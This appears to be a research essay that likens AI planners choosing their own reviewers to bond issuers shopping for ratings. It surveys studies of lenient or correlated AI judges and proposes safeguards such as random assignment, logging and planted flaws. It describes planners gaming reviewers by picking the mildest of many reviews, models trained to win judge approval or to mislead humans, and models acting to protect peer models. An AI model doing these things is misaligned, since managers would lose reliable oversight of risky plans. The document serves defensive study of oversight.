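AI evaluation is far smaller than the ratings business. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. There are few evaluators, which makes it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one, and the evaluators' concern about AI risk may make them stricter than ordinary contractors. Laws that require certificates could attract new companies that don't share this concern and give developers more choice, so the behavior of today's evaluators is a poor guide to how a large commercial market would work.

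Evaluators also rarely give a model a single grade that customers or regulators rely on. They often describe particular dangers at length in their reports and state what they could not test. A developer has less to gain from slanting such a report than an issuer has from raising a bond's rating to investment grade. This difference, too, would shrink if a certificate protected developers in court.

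No published study appears to show that a developer has obtained a milder safety finding by paying for it. The closest direct evidence is METR's admission that future access, not payment, influenced its judgment calls, though METR says its conclusions were unaffected. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because confidential contracts make paid leniency hard to detect and nobody seems to have run the comparison needed to detect it.

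Such a comparison would be easier for AI models than for bonds. A regulator could have a second team repeat a sample of tests within days, at some developers that chose their evaluators and some that did not. Each developer would have to keep the same version of its model available, since Brundage and colleagues report that updates during an evaluation can invalidate its results. Repeated tests could show whether an evaluator had understated a model's hacking skills, but not whether the evaluator's estimate of a rare catastrophe was right.

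## What happens if an AI planner picks the reviewer of its own plan?

AI systems now propose plans that are too long or too technical for the people in charge to check line by line. A company might ask one how to move its customer records to a new computer system and get back a plan with 4,000 steps. The managers who must approve the plan will probably read a page or two about it, possibly written by another AI system. In this section, the planner is the system that proposes the plan, and the reviewer is whoever summarizes or criticizes it for the managers.

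A planner that picks its own reviewer has the same power as an issuer that picks its rating agency. The planner usually also supplies the reviewer's information and may decide which reviews the managers see. Some coding assistants already go further and review the code they have just written, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026).

No published experiment appears to have let a planner choose among reviewers and then measured how many bad plans the reviewers approved. Researchers have studied parts of the problem separately, including how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes and what happens when developers train a model to win a reviewer's approval. The rest of the answer has to be inferred, mostly from rating agencies.

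### Picking the review or picking the reviewer

A planner can ask many reviewers and show the managers only the mildest answer, as in ratings shopping. Or it can ask one reviewer it already knows is lenient. A log of requests would expose the shopping but not the choice of a lenient reviewer, because the planner asked only one.

A planner may also be able to make a reviewer lenient by writing the reviewer's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four AI models that classify material as safe or unsafe. Looser instructions about what counts as unsafe changed between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. The models were arguably right to follow their instructions, so the planner shouldn't write the instructions for its reviewer.

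Leniency is harder to justify when the question has a correct answer. *SLMJury* (2026) found that one small model, when asked to be lenient, accepted wrong solutions if the reasoning looked plausible, while the strongest models tested hardly changed their verdicts. A company could therefore test how much such a request changes a reviewer's verdicts before relying on it.

### The mildest of a thousand reviews

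Suppose the plan for the customer records has a 5% chance of losing some of them. Each reviewer estimates this chance honestly, with errors that are normally distributed on a log scale. One standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 2.5% and 10%.

If the planner asks three reviewers and shows the mildest estimate, it understates the risk by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The managers would typically read that the risk is 2.8%. With 1,000 reviewers, the understatement is 3.24 standard deviations, and the managers would typically read:

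5% ÷ 2^3.24 ≈ 0.5%

The first ten reviews produce almost half of this effect, so a limit of ten would still leave a serious bias.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. As with rating agencies, a correlation of r between any two reviewers' errors multiplies the understatement by √(1 − r). If the reviewers are identical, r is 1 and the planner gains nothing by choosing among them, but they also share every mistake, so the managers would learn no more from all 1,000 reviews than from one.

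More generally, the average of n reviews has an error with a standard deviation of:

√(r + (1 − r) / n)

The table gives the results in standard deviations of a single reviewer's error. The first three rows show biases toward low risk. The last row shows the typical size of an error that could go in either direction.

| What the managers see | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.19 | r = 0.56 | Identical (r = 1) |
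|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest of 3 reviews | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Mildest of 10 reviews | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Mildest of 1,000 reviews | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Average of all 1,000 reviews | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1 |

### How similar are AI reviewers' mistakes?

The two middle columns use correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked AI models to pick the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. In a panel of six leading models and five smaller open ones, the correlation between errors was only 0.19.

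These figures are a rough guide to reviews of plans because they describe right-or-wrong choices, which are usually less correlated than the estimates behind them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also supports the general finding. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, about 5% of the total, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

It is less clear whether using reviewers from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three Google models.

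A varied panel of reviewers helps only if the managers see all of its verdicts. In the table, moving from similar to varied reviewers cuts the error of the average verdict from 0.75 to 0.44. But if the planner shows only the mildest review, the same change raises the bias from 2.15 to 2.92, because varied reviewers disagree more and the mildest review is milder.

### What takes the place of a fee?

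If a company sells the reviewer and charges for each use, it earns more when planners call the reviewer more often, so it has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency. If no one pays for the reviewer, the closest things to a fee are being called again, staying in service, and being trained on someone's approval.

A reviewer might judge a plan too favorably so that planners use it again, as a rating agency caters to an issuer. But the selection process can favor lenient reviewers even when none of them has this motive. Suppose a company tries ten honest reviewers and keeps the one whose reports its managers find most helpful. If managers like reports that let projects proceed, the company will tend to end up with a lenient reviewer.

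Training is more direct, because developers adjust a model to produce more of whatever earned a high score. If the reviewer's score depends on approval from the planner, or from the developer who wants the plan to succeed, we should expect the reviewer to become more lenient. This expectation comes partly from finance, because the training experiments described below trained the model under review, not the reviewer.

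There is some direct evidence that the stakes of a review affect AI reviewers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. The instructions sometimes included a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the model that wrote the response being retrained or shut down, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The responses stayed the same.

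The judges usually became more lenient. In the largest change, one model flagged 23.3% of a group of subtly harmful responses as unsafe when a high score meant release, down from 33.1%. The judge's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so a manager who read it would not have noticed their influence.

Most of the changes were smaller than this. The judges also wrongly flagged fewer harmless responses. None of the four versions of the instructions added an irrelevant sentence as a control, so part of the effect may come from adding any sentence at all. The consequences were for the model under review, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer would be lenient to keep its own position. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another AI model without being told to, especially if that model has been cooperative.

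### Training a model against its judge

The clearest evidence about optimizing for a reviewer's approval comes from school mathematics, where a researcher can check every answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

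Rewarding approval seems to have caused this. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

A panel of judges helped little. Zhou gave the wrong answers to models from three families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the training. The training had used only one of these judges, so the model had learned to make mistakes that other judges also tended to miss.

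Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without working through the problems. The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so the pass rate can be inflated less when the model is more accurate. In a test where the model could reason and started with 84% of its answers correct, the gap was about 9 percentage points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the smaller gap should not reassure a manager whose main worry is the occasional bad plan.

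Human reviewers can also be misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after models were trained on human feedback, human approval of their programs rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of programs that people misjudged rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. In the sales task, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4% for one model and from 2.3% to as much as 2.6% for the other. These increases are small in absolute terms, and one model's posts contained less disinformation after training, but most measures of harmful content rose. In a separate check of one model, real people preferred the trained version's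 pitches 56% of the time, so simulated approval carried over to human readers.

### When the planner and the reviewer share a mistake

A planner can benefit from a reviewer's errors without being trained against it, by writing several versions of a plan and keeping the ones the reviewer rates highly. Arrangers similarly adjusted mortgage deals until the deals passed an agency's model. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this on four small programming tasks. In each of 12 rounds, one model wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from an AI judge. Gozel then used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

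One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals of numbers. In two runs of 96 programs each, the judge gave high scores to 90 programs in one run and 93 in the other that failed the hidden tests. The best-scoring program merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for giving it a perfect score.

The counts overstate the number of independent errors by the judge, because later programs descended from earlier ones. The error also appeared in the first round, so it took little searching to find a weakness. The program writer and the judge apparently misunderstood the task in the same way. Likewise, if a planner picks a reviewer that reasons as it does, the reviewer may approve a bad plan even if neither is dishonest.

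Gozel and Zhou both tested a defense in which the judge commits to its own answer before using the candidate answer, then accepts the candidate only if the two match. In Zhou's experiment, this cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2%. A weaker version, which told the judge to solve the problem with the candidate answer in view, left that share at 72%. None of the 24 default setups Gozel examined in widely used evaluation software made the judge commit first.

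The defense depends on the judge being able to do the task. It eliminated the errors on Gozel's interval task, where the judge's own answer was correct. On another task the judge's answer was wrong, and the number of bad programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Two other tasks showed no problem under either method. The study was small, so the exact rates probably won't apply elsewhere. The defense is also harder to use on a business plan, because two good plans can differ. A reviewer could at least write down the main risks it expects before reading the planner's account of them.

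### What the planner lets the reviewer see

The planner usually writes the document the reviewer reads, and may also write the record of its own tests. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges rely on such accounts. People labeled 1,019 records of AI agents using computers, and 27 models then judged whether each agent had completed its task. In two thirds of their mistakes, the models accepted an unfinished task as complete.

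When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text, the judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and 22.7% of their verdicts changed. Using different screenshots changed only 5 to 7% of verdicts. They conclude that judges rely on the agent's own account, which can mislead them if it confidently claims success. But the text also recorded what the agent did. When they removed only the agent's reasoning and left its actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which means much of the judges' reliance on the text was reasonable.

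Hiding the planner's reasoning from the reviewer can also show whether a good review depends on style. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a comparison in which seven models seemed to perform better in a new operating mode. Six of them lost most of that advantage when the judge saw only what a user would hear. When a judge from another model family scored the full transcripts, all seven scored worse in the new mode.

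A planner that reviews its own plan may also judge it too favorably. Khullar and colleagues found that ten models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the work did not have this effect. Starting a new conversation for the review should therefore help, though the model may still make the same mistakes as the planner.

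### Do people catch what the reviewer misses?

The managers might notice a bad plan even if the review is mild. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people, some of whom had help from an AI model. Groups of three identified 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with two kinds of help. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, so people seem to have become more willing to approve plans.

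Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not prove the help caused the change, but the wider results show the same pattern. On questions that one of the AI models got wrong, unassisted groups were right 37% of the time and groups with that model's help were right 21% of the time. Unassisted people's errors were also less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60). A person may therefore be a better second reviewer than another AI model, as long as the person judges the plan before reading the first review.

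A planner that could choose the most reassuring review might mislead people more than the AI help in this study, which nobody had picked to make a plan look good. The experiment did not test this inference.

### How planners differ from bond issuers

A manufacturer might pay a rating agency at least $100,000 to rate a large bond, so a thousand ratings would cost at least $100 million. In Sun and colleagues' study, judging all 1,019 records once with the two most accurate models cost between $45 and $100. An AI planner could buy a thousand reviews of similar length for about the same amount. Reviews of a longer plan would cost more, but the planner could still afford far more opinions than any issuer.

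It may not even need different reviewers. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge on the same record again, 6 to 9% of the verdicts changed. Suppose a reviewer rejects a borderline plan nine times out of ten. If the planner can run it 50 times, the chance of at least one approval is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The flips are probably concentrated in borderline cases, so this would not rescue a plan that the reviewer always rejects.

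The low cost of reviews also helps the managers, so it is dangerous mainly when the planner controls the review. Managers can repeat a review on an unchanged plan, ask another reviewer within minutes, or choose one by lottery, without worrying that the reviewer will refuse the work as a rating agency might. The software that connects the planner to its reviewers can also record every request, whereas regulators have struggled to learn about informal conversations between banks and rating agencies.

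### Assigning reviewers and counting the reviews

Suppose one reviewer in ten would approve a dangerous plan. A planner that can identify and choose that reviewer can get approval every time. If someone else assigns the reviewer at random, the chance of approval falls to 10%. But if the planner can change a few words and resubmit the plan for a new random assignment, the chance of at least one approval rises to 52% over seven attempts.

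The company could prevent this by keeping the same reviewer through all revisions, but the planner would then have many chances to learn what that reviewer misses. A better rule might be to keep one reviewer during drafting and draw another for the final version, with no second draw if that reviewer rejects the plan. Any change after approval should also require a new review. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that the findings of audits of AI developers lapse when important assumptions no longer hold.

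Random assignment does not help if every reviewer in the pool shares the planner's mistake. This is likely if one developer built them all, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that it can happen even when they come from several developers.

A log of every review would stop the planner from hiding the harsh ones, but only if the managers can use it. They won't read a thousand reports, but they could look at the number of requests, the average risk estimate and how widely the estimates vary. Looking only at the harshest review would be a mistake, because the harshest of a thousand honest estimates overstates the risk as much as the mildest understates it.

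A planner could also test drafts on a copy of the reviewer, as arrangers could with agencies' published models, and the log would not record it. Keeping the reviewer's identity secret may not prevent this, because the wrong answers in Zhou's experiment also fooled judges that played no part in the training. The company would have to log the planner's internal drafts as well as its official requests, but the planner might still predict a reviewer's response without writing a separate draft.

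### Rewards and back-checks

A company can make a reviewer's reward independent of its verdict only if it ignores approval rates and planners' ratings when deciding which reviewers to keep or how to train them. Given what Gupta and colleagues found, it could also avoid telling the reviewer what happens to the planner after a bad review, though the reviewer might still guess from the plan. Like a flat fee paid to a rating agency, a reward that doesn't depend on the verdict gives the reviewer no reason to be careful.

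To reward accuracy, the company has to measure it. It could insert known flaws into harmless plans and count how many the reviewer finds. If a reviewer is supposed to catch 90% of flaws but catches only 80%, a test with about 80 planted flaws would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a reviewer that does catch 90%. The company could run this test in a day, while investors may need years of defaults to judge a rating agency.

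Planted flaws test only whether a reviewer catches the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. A reviewer might also recognize the test and take more care. Hidden tests like Gozel's check the real work, but they suit a program better than a plan whose worst outcome is a rare disaster. As with bonds, a second opinion on the risk of such a disaster is only another estimate.

A second AI judge is weaker still as a back-check. If it disagrees with the first, the managers know that something is wrong but not which judge to believe. Rewriting the reviewer's instructions may not solve the problem either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared a judge of code quality with expert labels over six rounds of changes. Tighter definitions and added checks did not produce a lasting improvement. The only change that did was making the judge write its reasons before its score, and even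 then it matched the experts exactly in just 52% of cases.

### Access to the whole plan

A reviewer that sees only the planner's summary cannot find a danger the summary leaves out, so it should have the full plan and, where possible, the evidence behind it. For the customer records, the reviewer should be able to inspect the old database and rerun the migration test itself instead of relying on the planner's report that it succeeded.

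A reviewer with full access to a 4,000-step plan could still miss one dangerous step that looks routine, especially if the planner's explanation draws attention away from it. The reviewer could examine a random sample of steps before reading the explanation. But a sample of 400 would have only a 10% chance of including the dangerous step, so the reviewer should also inspect every step that could delete or expose data.

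The managers may also want to keep customer records secret from an outside reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarize material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. This may be a sensible compromise, but the auditor then relies on another summary, and someone has to choose the system that writes it.

### Approvers who want a yes

All of these rules depend on the managers wanting to know whether the plan is safe. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing the migration by December may prefer not to know, especially if a data loss would mostly harm customers. He is then like a life insurer that wants a high rating to reduce its capital charge.

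Assigning reviewers at random does little if this manager controls the draw or can overrule the result. He can read only the one mild review in a complete log, dismiss a failed back-check as unrealistic, or replace a strict reviewer for delaying projects. Someone else can at least find the evidence in the log later. To stop the plan before it is carried out, the reviews must also go to someone who has the power to reject it and who would bear the loss or has a duty to those who would.

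### When the planner knows who is competent

The best reason to let a planner suggest reviewers is that it may know what expertise the plan requires. A manager could make a mistake by defaulting to the most capable and expensive model. On Gozel's interval task, the more expensive judge solved the problem in one of three attempts, while a smaller, cheaper model solved it in all three. The smaller model was also much harder to fool. Only 4 of 96 programs got a high score from it despite failing the hidden tests.

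A specialist's expertise can outweigh the bias introduced when the planner chooses the reviewer. Suppose a specialist's error has a standard deviation of 1 and a generalist's has a standard deviation of 2. A randomly assigned generalist then has an average squared error of 4. If the planner asks three specialists and shows the managers only the mildest estimate, the average squared error is 1.28, so the managers are still better off. The error rises to 2.71 with ten specialists, passes the generalist's somewhere above twenty, and reaches about 10.6 with 1,000.

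This comparison assumes that the specialists' errors are independent and that the planner does not know which specialists are lenient. If it does, even a short list of suggestions could be badly biased.

A company can get most of the benefit of letting the planner choose by having it nominate reviewers and explain each one's expertise. Someone else then tests the nominees on similar tasks with known answers and draws one at random from those that pass. Gozel's tests of this kind cost about 15 pence for the expensive model and 3 pence for the cheap one. The company should also draw a second reviewer from outside the planner's list, because even competent nominees might all miss the same problems as the planner.
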